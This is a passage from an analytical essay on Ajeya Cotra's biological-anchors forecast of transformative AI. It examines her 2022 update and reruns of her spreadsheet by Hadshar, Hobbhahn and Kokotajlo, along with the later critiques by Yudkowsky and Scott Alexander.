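In the 2020 model, algorithms, hardware and spending all follow trend lines that Cotra said she had not thought much about. By 2022 she preferred to model how much progress a given investment in research produces. If AI products begin to make money, companies will invest more in research on chips and algorithms than they did in the past, and progress should be faster than the historical trend. Early AI systems might also do some of the research, which would increase the total effort beyond what hiring more people could achieve.

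In the spreadsheet, this would mean shorter halving times for the price of computation and for the training requirement. Cotra did not say how much shorter. Shulman had raised the point, and Davidson was researching it. The wiki entry *Ajeya Cotra* reproduces a passage from the blog that attributes some of her move to 2040 to reading Davidson's work and finding it convincing. His model's ten-year shift matches hers but does not confirm it, because his work was one of several reasons she moved.

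The continued success of deep learning mattered less. Her spreadsheet already gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, and 80% is also the combined weight of the five anchors below evolution. She became modestly more confident because deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but did not. Raising the 80% to 85%, with the increase split among the five anchors in proportion to their weights, would add only about one percentage point to the probability of transformative AI by 2036.

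She was also surprised by how fast models had improved on some benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Progress on several was faster than forecasters had predicted. Her method had never been much help in predicting such near-term results, because it compares models with brains. She joked that predicting them this way would require knowing how well a mouse could code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. She counted the surprise as some evidence for shorter timelines, but was unsure how much, and acknowledged that it might deserve more weight than she gave it.

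A commenter replied that most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. He argued that the record-setting models on both benchmarks combined fairly simple, familiar techniques with a massive amount of computation. If so, the results fit Cotra's view that computation drives progress, and they give little support to the idea that automating human researchers would make progress many times faster.

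### The price of computation

The last of her reasons is the only one that she expressed as a change to a single number. In 2020 she had assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, and she now thought this too low by a factor of nearly ten:

**2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4**

The first factor accounts for a newer chip. The V100 was already being phased out in 2020, and its successor, the A100, performed two to three times as much computation per dollar. The second accounts for cheaper rent, since large companies paid less than the $1 an hour she had used, by a similar factor. The factor of 1.5 accounts for better use of the hardware, since developers had gone from achieving about a third of a chip's rated speed to about half.

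Cotra left the halving time at about 2.5 years, which she understood had roughly held since 2020. The correction therefore raises affordable computation by the same factor in every year.

### Reasons for a longer forecast

Cotra also gave some reasons to expect TAI later, though she considered them much weaker. One was that a $1 billion training run by 2025 looked somewhat less likely after the market downturn. If the largest run that year cost only $300 million, her conservative figure from 2020, this would cancel about half of the price correction on a logarithmic scale.

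She had also expected more from the companies that sold language models. She had hoped that by 2022 there would be personal assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex seemed to. The models might have been less impressive than she had thought, or harder to make money from. One reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies such as Google were holding back products for fear that a model would produce something harmful in public. In that case, slow sales would be weak evidence of what the models could do.

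The most disputed of these reasons was DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result. DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models of various sizes and found that the most efficient way to use computation is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. In Cotra's formula, data grows more slowly than model size, so a brain-sized model would need more training data and computation than she had thought.

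The size of the increase depends on how much larger the model is than existing ones. Commenting under *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton thought that a tenfold increase, for a model 100,000 times larger, would delay the forecast by a few years. For Cotra's central model, which has only about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 4.4. Another commenter looked up Cotra's original assumption and concluded that the news mattered less than he had thought, because her distribution already gave substantial probability to data growing at least in proportion to parameters.

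Several readers thought that Chinchilla could not be a reason for longer timelines, because an extra option cannot delay anything. Developers had learned how to get a better model for the same money, they reasoned, but could still use the older recipe, which worked as well as before.

Cotra's model sets the size of the AI model from estimates of the brain and then estimates how much data an AI model of that size needs, rather than when AI will reach a given level of performance. In the discussion of the Chinchilla paper, a commenter wrote that Cotra's model is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'" and takes no account of how much better that AI model becomes as training improves. Cotra agreed that Chinchilla would shorten the timelines of somebody who started from how impressive GPT-3 was and guessed how much more computation was needed. GPT-3 performed worse than it could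 have with the same training computation, so less scaling should be necessary.

This explains why the spreadsheet gives a later date, but it is not a good reason to expect one. If a brain-sized model trained on the old amount of data would have been transformative, it still would be. The requirement rises only if the brain's size indicates how large a model must be when trained on the ideal amount of data, which assumes that evolution gave the brain the best ratio of size to data. One reader argued that it probably did not. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in more each second, and both have disadvantages, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would be if experience were easier to get. A smaller model with more data might then match them.

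Others disputed that too, arguing that a larger network learns faster from each new experience, or that brains inherit much of their data from evolution as inborn structure. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest, so Chinchilla is weak evidence in either direction, and Cotra was right to give it little weight.

One reader raised the possibility of government intervention, which neither forecast includes. The reader argued that governments might regulate AI heavily, and that a determined group of them could slow development because only a few enormously expensive factories can make advanced chips. If they delayed TAI by 20 years, a forecast that assumes no intervention would look very bad in hindsight, even if its other inputs were sound. Another commenter expected governments to react too late.

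Cotra also listed some popular arguments for short timelines that she still rejected. She did not expect researchers to stumble on some core of intelligence that would suddenly make AI systems general. Coding models could already do a little of a researcher's job, and she thought they would take over more and more of it, perhaps rapidly. She gave only about a 15% chance that training a transformative model would cost under $10 billion, and a similar chance that the company training it would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology firms.

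### How much of the increase comes from the price

Cotra never said how much each of her reasons contributed to the 20-point increase. The estimates below, which are not hers, come from changing one or two inputs at a time in the same approximation of her spreadsheet that gave each anchor's contribution in 2020.

| Inputs | Estimated output for 2036 |
|---|---|
| 2020 inputs | 17% |
| Corrected price | 24% |
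| Corrected price, with Chinchilla's factor of 4.4 on the neural network anchors | 20% |
| Corrected price, with a model a tenth of the size | 35% |
| Corrected price, with all the medium-horizon and long-horizon weight moved to the short horizon | 41% |
| Corrected price, with a weight of 35% on GPT-N | 41% |

Correcting the price adds six to seven percentage points to the model's probability of transformative AI by 2036. A rougher check gives a similar result, since a factor of 9.4 equals about three years of growth under the short-horizon anchor, and the original probability rises by a little over two points a year after 2036.

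These figures are model outputs, while the 35% is Cotra's stated forecast. In 2020 her stated figure was about 86% of the model's output. If the same ratio held in 2022, the corrected price alone would raise her forecast from 15% to about 20%, and her stated 35% would correspond to an output of about 41%. The price would then account for about 5 of the 20 percentage points. It would multiply the odds by about 1.4, and everything else would have to multiply them by about 2.1 to reach the total factor of 3.

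The change in the compute price matters relatively more for 2030. It raises the model's probability of transformative AI by that year from about 8% to about 11%, about half of the way to the 15% that Cotra stated.

The remaining 15 points for 2036 must come mostly from the lower bar and the shorter horizons, with some help from faster research. Moving weight between the original anchors is unlikely to explain them, because the output only just reaches 41% even if all 45 points of weight on the medium and long horizons move to the short one. Giving the GPT-N hypothesis 35 points of weight, taken proportionally from the other hypotheses, is enough, because a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP has about a 72% chance of being affordable by 2036 at the corrected price. If Chinchilla's factor also applies, GPT-N needs a weight of about 46%.

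A smaller model makes the increase much easier to explain. Shrinking the model tenfold raises the probability to about 35% without changing the weights, and putting a weight of only 10% on GPT-N then raises it to 41%. A tenfold reduction is well within the three orders of magnitude of uncertainty Cotra allowed for model size in 2020. A plausible reason for the reduction is that the model would have to automate only one field instead of all of them.

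So the model can produce about 35% without any extreme input. Cotra may have reached her 35% differently, since other combinations of inputs would fit equally well, including some with faster algorithmic progress. But about three quarters of the increase depends on judgments about what a transformative model must do and how it will learn to do it, and the rest comes from a correction that anyone could check against chip prices.

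### An uneven forecast

Readers soon noticed that the new probabilities do not rise smoothly.

| Period | Points added | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10 | about 2.5 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 1 |

Taken literally, the forecast makes TAI about twice as likely in each year before 2026 as in each of the next four years, and then much more likely again. One commenter called this "really weird" and suggested that the forecast would be more coherent if the cumulative probability reached 10% in 2027 or 2028. Another preferred to keep the 2026 date and lower its probability to 5%. Either change makes the yearly probability rise steadily until 2040.

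Cotra conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit too high. She said she was tempted to move the 10% date to 2027 or 2028, though she expected that intuition to change from day to day. Someone else partly defended the 2026 figure, arguing that if the rapid growth in training computation had to end before 2026, a breakthrough would be most likely during the years of fastest growth. That could justify a higher probability in those early years, but the forecast would then need another reason for the rise after 2030.

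The fall in the yearly probability after 2040 drew more criticism. The figures imply a 23% chance that TAI arrives in the four years after 2036 if it has not arrived by then, but only a 20% chance that it arrives in the ten years after 2040 if it has not arrived by then. One reader said he would give a much higher probability for that decade, under the same condition.

Cotra defended the general shape of her forecast, in which the yearly probability of TAI eventually falls. In 2022, developers could increase spending on training quickly because they were starting from a low level, and each large increase brought another chance of reaching TAI. By the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and could not keep multiplying it, so each year would bring a smaller chance of TAI. She added that if the arguments behind her early dates proved wrong, she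 would fall back on simple assumptions under which the probability climbs very slowly.

Critics replied that Cotra would have to be quite sure that growth slows at around 2040. Someone unsure of the date has to average over earlier and later slowdowns, which smooths out the drop. Cotra admitted that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them longer. Her critics were right that a slowdown justifies a gradual decline, but not a fall from nearly four percentage points a year to one.

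None of the proposed fixes changes the 35%. The early dip does affect how the forecast should change as time passes without TAI. Someone who accepts all of Cotra's numbers, reaches the end of 2026 without TAI and learns nothing else would put the probability by 2036 at about 28%. If the probability by 2026 had been 5% instead of 10%, that figure would be about 32%.

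## How far the early probability depends on disputed inputs

Cotra published her spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast changes. Several people have done so, and the medians in their central results range from about 2030 to about 2090, even though they kept the structure of her model and changed only some of the numbers.

### The superforecasters' inputs

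Hadshar ran the model with superforecasters' answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament had not asked about the training requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate for that and changed only spending, algorithmic progress and the price of computation.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |
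| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |

The conservative and aggressive rows mark a 90% confidence interval for the group's median forecast. Individual forecasters disagreed by more than that.

Hadshar gives no figure for 2036, but linear interpolation between 2030 and 2050 gives 8% for the median inputs. Cotra's curve rises slowly at first and covers only about a quarter of its 2030–2050 increase by 2036. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape, the figure is a little over 7%. Both figures are below Karnofsky's 10% threshold. The same interpolation gives about 3% for the most conservative inputs and about 13% for the most aggressive.

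According to Hadshar, most of the gap with Cotra comes from how fast spending on the largest training run grows after 2025 and, to a lesser extent, how fast the price of computation falls. At the superforecasters' rate of spending growth, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. The long-run disagreement over prices is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will arrive. Some of the short-run disagreement comes from the wording of the question. Cotra counted savings specific to machine learning, such as moving less data around a chip, while the tournament asked for the retail price of computing power, using a general measure of speed.

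Those two inputs matter most for 2050 and 2100, when differences in growth rates have had decades to compound. Over eleven years the starting point matters more. The approximation of Cotra's spreadsheet that reproduces her 17% for 2036 makes it possible to swap in one superforecaster input at a time:

- starting from a $35 million run instead of a $1 billion one lowers the output to about 10%;
- the slower growth in spending lowers it to about 12%;
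- the slower fall in prices lowers it to about 14%;
- the faster progress in algorithms raises it to about 22%.

So the input that most lowers the 2036 figure was already out of date by 2023. The superforecasters' figure for computation per dollar was also wrong by then. Epoch AI's estimate lay outside the 90% interval, with computation cheaper than forecast. The growth rates had not been tested, but Hadshar had inferred them from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so an error in the 2024 forecast affects them too.

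Changing only the starting point, to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and keeping all the superforecasters' growth rates raises the approximation from below 10% to about 14% by 2036. This is still lower than Cotra's output.

The tournament also included specialists in various risks to humanity. Their inputs mostly gave results similar to the superforecasters', but their most aggressive inputs gave a probability of about 51% by 2050, compared with 32% for the superforecasters. Too few of the specialists worked on AI for Hadshar to analyse the AI specialists separately.

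The superforecasters themselves did not believe these outputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Their median for AGI by 2070 was 13%, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour or to change the world about as much. Most of them evidently did not accept Cotra's assumptions, as Hadshar also says. Their answers were not entirely coherent, since they gave growth above 15% by 2100 a probability of only 3%, lower than their 3.75% for 2070.

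Rose Hadshar also estimated the disputed inputs, assuming that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $650 million, that spending would double every three years, and that Cotra's halving times for algorithms should be about a third shorter. These inputs gave a probability of about 53% for transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's own. Hadshar declined to treat this as a personal forecast, having formed no view on how much compute training would require.

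### A smaller model and a median of 2036

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reworked Cotra's code in 2022 because he thought that her report gave too little probability to short timelines and that some of its inputs were inaccurate. He says he collected his disagreements first and would have argued for longer timelines if they had supported that.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
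|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time for algorithms (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Halving time for the price of computation (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Speed of the model compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Weight on the short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on the medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Weight on the long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
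| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

His best guess therefore gives 50% by 2036, about three times Cotra's output. In the approximation, his most visible change, the new weights, raises the 2036 figure only from 17% to about 22% on its own. His faster algorithms alone raise it to about 23%. Changing only the size of the model doubles it to about 34%. His model is about 30 times smaller than Cotra's, which cuts the requirement under the neural network anchors by a factor of about 500. All his changes together give about 45% in the approximation, reasonably close to the 50% from his own code.

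Hobbhahn guessed that building the system and seeing its economic effects would take up to four years after the training run became affordable. If the delay is two years, his estimates imply a probability of roughly 43% for transformative AI itself by 2036.

He also published what he called his independent impression, with a median of 2041. It allowed for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and things nobody had thought of, which the model omits. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version gave dates that were too late.

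His more general criticism was that Cotra's model is overconfident, because it treats the halving times for algorithms and prices as fixed numbers when nobody knows them that precisely. Astral Codex Ten agrees, and suggests that giving these inputs probability distributions might have shown in advance how much the result depended on them. Doing so would also have changed the early probability, because a small chance of very fast progress raises the probability of an early date more than an equal chance of slow progress lowers it.

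### A recollection of 2030

The shortest timeline anyone reports getting from the spreadsheet is Daniel Kokotajlo's, with a median of around 2030. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who worked at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In a 2025 online argument about Open Philanthropy's past views on AI timelines, he recalled getting this result when the report came out, by changing Cotra's parameters to values he thought more accurate.

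He had made a similar claim in 2023 in response to the superforecaster comparison. He said that the training requirement is by far the most important and most subjective input, and that replacing Cotra's distribution for it with one he found reasonable would move the median to about 2030 with everything else unchanged. When asked for a write-up of his reasons, he had only a short summary and some posts on narrower points, so his 2030 figure is a recollection that nobody else can check line by line.

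His assumption can be estimated from Cotra's other inputs, which imply that a developer in 2030 can afford the equivalent of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. For the median to fall in 2030, half the probability has to lie below that amount. That is close to the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought least likely, and about 1/500 of the median of her short-horizon network.

Hadshar accepted that the requirement mattered more, but replied that the other inputs are negligible only under Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. Under Cotra's view, the superforecasters' inputs move the median by 40 years.

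### Whether such an adjustable model can inform anyone

The table collects the 2036 figures from all these versions. Those marked with an asterisk are interpolated between published years.

| Inputs | Probability by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most conservative | about 3%* |
| Superforecasters, median | 7–8%* |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | about 13%* |
| Cotra, 2020 | 17% |
| Hobbhahn, independent impression | about 35%* |
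| Hobbhahn, best guess | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | over 50% |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | about 67%* |

In the 2025 argument, Yudkowsky criticized this flexibility. He asked Kokotajlo why, if the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. He regarded Cotra's foundation as worthless and said he would probably dismiss any argument built on it, including arguments for the short timelines he found plausible.

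Kokotajlo answered that in his case, playing with the model had instead shifted his intuitions. Elsewhere he described Cotra's report as one of the main things that moved him from expecting AGI around 2050 to around 2030. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that he uses a model to spell out his intuitions, refine them and sometimes change them.

One defender of Yudkowsky's position explained the problem using Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, which is often good enough. But the method relies on each guess being roughly right. Cotra's range for the effective horizon length alone runs from one second to a billion seconds, and averaging over several anchors does not help if the person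 choosing them has no idea what determines the answer.

Another participant compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation. Drake's original inputs implied between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations. Astronomers' failure to find any is a reason to distrust the inputs, but it doesn't show that the equation is wrong.

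Karnofsky had defended the model against Yudkowsky in 2021 on different grounds. He thought its purpose was to bound timelines by showing which dates are hard to defend, not to pinpoint the year, so he did not need its central estimate to be accurate. But it isn't obvious whether the model provides an upper or a lower bound. According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first treated the date of a single enormous training run as an upper bound, later gave reasons for treating it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as a central estimate.

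The spread of 2036 figures supports Yudkowsky on one important point, that a single probability from this model, whether 17% or 50%, depends largely on what its user thinks about the training requirement. Cotra's biological quantities are too imprecise to settle that requirement. Hobbhahn could double the probability by choosing a brain-sized model over a larger one, and both sizes were within Cotra's range of uncertainty.

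But some inputs are less open to dispute than others. Anyone can look up what a chip costs or how much computation xAI used, and those facts remove much of the case for the lowest figures in the table. With Grok 4 as the starting point, the superforecasters' median inputs give about 14%. It is then hard to get below 10% for 2036 while accepting Cotra's premise that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough. This is the kind of bound Karnofsky had in mind. It does not constrain someone who rejects the premise, as most of the superforecasters seem to have done.

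The framework sets no comparable upper bound on the probability of TAI by 2036, so Karnofsky's defence supports only a lower bound for that date. The framework doesn't rule out a requirement as low as Kokotajlo's, so it can't be used to refute a forecaster who thinks TAI by 2036 is very likely.

### The diagnosis of 2026

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the report's premises were good but its median now seemed about twenty years too late. He blamed Cotra's estimate for algorithms. He cited John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with later data, which showed effective computation (the quantity of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6.

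On those figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, because efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by 30%. The rest comes from faster growth in computation itself, including longer training runs. If anything, 3.6 is too high for Cotra's forecast, since her own trends for the years after 2025 amount to a little over a doubling each year for the short-horizon anchor.

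Alexander thinks correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Neither he nor Crox says how the correction would change the probability by 2036. The estimates below use the same approximation as before, with Cotra's original price and spending, her original weights, and no limit on how far algorithms can improve.

| Progress in algorithms | Applied to the short-horizon anchor only | Applied to every anchor |
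|---|---|---|
| Cotra's halving times from 2025 | 17% | 17% |
| A 240-fold gain by 2025, then Cotra's halving times | 23% | 34% |
| Threefold a year from 2025 to 2036, with none before | 26% | 46% |
| Threefold a year from 2020 to 2036 | 28% | 64% |

The second row uses only progress that has already happened, but how much it raises the forecast depends on whether the gains measured on language models carry over to longer horizons. The gains add about six points if they apply only to the short horizon, and double the forecast if they apply to every anchor. Nobody has tested whether applying them to every anchor is justified.

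The two lower rows also assume that algorithms keep improving at the recent rate until 2036. Alexander argues that progress has been fast because frontier AI still has plenty of easy improvements left. One reader of the retrospective asked whether progress should then slow down once researchers have made them. Alexander was not sure, but he thought that making a given level of intelligence cheaper would run into diminishing returns, while pushing the frontier forward might not.

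Alexander's claim that one correction nearly fixes the forecast holds only under the more generous assumptions. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year for every anchor, the median moves from around 2052 to about 2037, or to about 2033 if the tripling is counted from 2020. The median does not move this far if Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress are kept, because algorithms improving at that rate would reach the short-horizon limit in just over four years. However fast progress is, the ceilings keep the probability by 2036 to at most about 27%. Anyone who changes only the halving times in her spreadsheet will therefore underestimate the effect of faster progress.

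Hobbhahn's complaint about fixed inputs also applies here. If Cotra had given equal chances to her own halving times and to a threefold annual gain on every anchor from 2025, without ceilings, and had changed nothing else, her output would have been about 32%, halfway between 17% and 46%.

Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, had argued years earlier that the model's result depends mainly on a different trend, the falling price of computation. On this view, the model is an elaborate way of assuming that the price will keep falling, because after enough decades even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten credits Nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and with noticing how little research supported the input for algorithms. But the falling price of computation matters less for early dates. If the price stopped falling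 in 2025, the approximation would still give about 11% by 2036.

### The charge that the requirement was wrong

Several replies to Alexander's retrospective disputed his claim that the biological half of the model had held up. The most specific came from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Alexander found it interesting enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422* (2026), where he asked whether everybody had missed it.

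He objects to Cotra's allowance for engineers being worse designers than evolution, which he gives as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. Hardly any of the comparisons behind it, such as the one between dialysis machines and kidneys, concern the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone using the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would reach nearly the same answer and call it the present state of the art.

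This matters because the model then assumes that algorithms improve from that starting point. A 20-year uncertainty about which date the estimate describes makes the requirement uncertain by two to three orders of magnitude at Cotra's halving times of two or three years, and by nine at a halving time of eight months. Faster progress therefore makes the starting value more important and its weak basis harder to excuse. Schneider-Joseph added that the paper behind Cotra's halving times also reported halving times between 25 days and six months on other tasks, mostly for harder problems and newer kinds of network.

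The early probability is very sensitive to the assumed size of the transformative model, which Cotra allowed to vary by a factor of ten in either direction. If the model has to be ten times larger than she assumed, her 2020 output for 2036 falls from 17% to about 10%. If it can be ten times smaller, the output rises to about 28%. Both figures keep her assumptions about the weights, the price of computation and the algorithms, which can also be disputed.

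Other critics thought the anchors themselves were absurd. They directed most of their ridicule at the evolution anchor, which includes computation done by nematode worms. One writer argued that the computation done by individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that an analyst who leaves such a number in the model gives readers a reason to doubt the others. This is arguable as a comment on the analyst's judgment, but it is a weak objection to the 2036 figure because the evolution anchor contributes almost nothing to it.

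Alexander accepted that several anchors were probably wrong but argued that it made little difference, because the high and low ones cancel out. On this view, a model that keeps only a brain-sized network with a medium horizon (hours to days) gives nearly the same estimate. That holds for the median, but the early probability still depends on which anchors are kept, because an anchor that is far too high can't take away more probability than its weight. With all 90 points of weight on the medium horizon, the simpler model gives about 13% by 2036 instead of the full model's 17%, and about 3% by 2030 instead of 8%.

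Alexander's other argument about the anchors is less convincing. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that models could complete many tasks that take people hours. He concluded that this rules out the anchor that assumes a horizon of seconds, since AI has passed that point without becoming transformative. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, which differs from Cotra's effective horizon length. A model could learn mostly from feedback on single words and still complete a task that takes a person an afternoon. If it does, that is evidence for short horizons. METR's results do show that models of the current size are not yet transformative, which counts against the lowest requirements under any anchor.

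### Computation after training

In his 2021 critique of the model, Yudkowsky predicted that if deep learning as Cotra described it would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would find something better before then. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, credits the reasoning but notes that the new paradigm has not appeared. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, much as Cotra had expected. The one notable exception came in 2024, when models began to use much more computation to work through a problem before replying. Alexander judges this too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

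Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Alexander had misread him, and Alexander edited the passage. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that an improvement well within deep learning would invalidate the calculation if it saved more computation than a halving every two years would. He said Cotra's assumptions covered a much narrower set of methods than deep learning as a whole, and that computation done when a model is used was exactly the sort of departure he had expected. He said he had not mentioned the specific idea because he didn't want to draw attention to it.

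A supporter of Yudkowsky pointed out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. A supporter of Cotra answered that extra computation when running a model soon costs more than hiring a person, so it brings a one-off gain and does not change the long-run trend.

Cotra's framework can account for part of this. Any technique that reaches the same performance with less training lowers the training requirement, which the model includes as algorithmic progress. But it leaves out the cost of running the finished system. If each answer is expensive, a developer may be able to afford the training run in 2036 but not enough copies to transform the economy. So the new methods bring forward the date that Cotra's model calculates, but also make it a less reliable estimate of when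 TAI will arrive.

Yudkowsky's argument implied that the 2050s were too late an estimate for transformative AI, which most participants in the 2026 debate accepted. In that respect it did better than Cotra's model. But it included no probability for 2036, so it cannot replace the number he criticised.

### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's views continued to change after 2022. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from late 2023, she, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each gave a median estimate of how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Cotra's answer puts her median near the end of 2036.

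The question was whether AI could do the jobs, which may happen years before employers hand them over or economic growth speeds up. Her answer therefore does not mean that she had raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 35% to 50%. The milestone is close to the virtual human in her 2020 report, though.

By 2025 Cotra's dates were earlier still. After Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published his timelines for a capability milestone considerably weaker than TAI, she replied that hers were similar, but about a year later at the 25th percentile and one or two years later at the median. That put her at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. A participant in the 2025 argument noted that her 2020 spreadsheet gives about 5% and 10% for those dates, so her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold.

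Part of that increase comes from the easier milestone. Another participant thought that going from that milestone to TAI would add about two years to the median. If Cotra agreed, her median for TAI would be around 2033 or 2034 and her probability by 2036 would be above 50%, but she did not give that figure.
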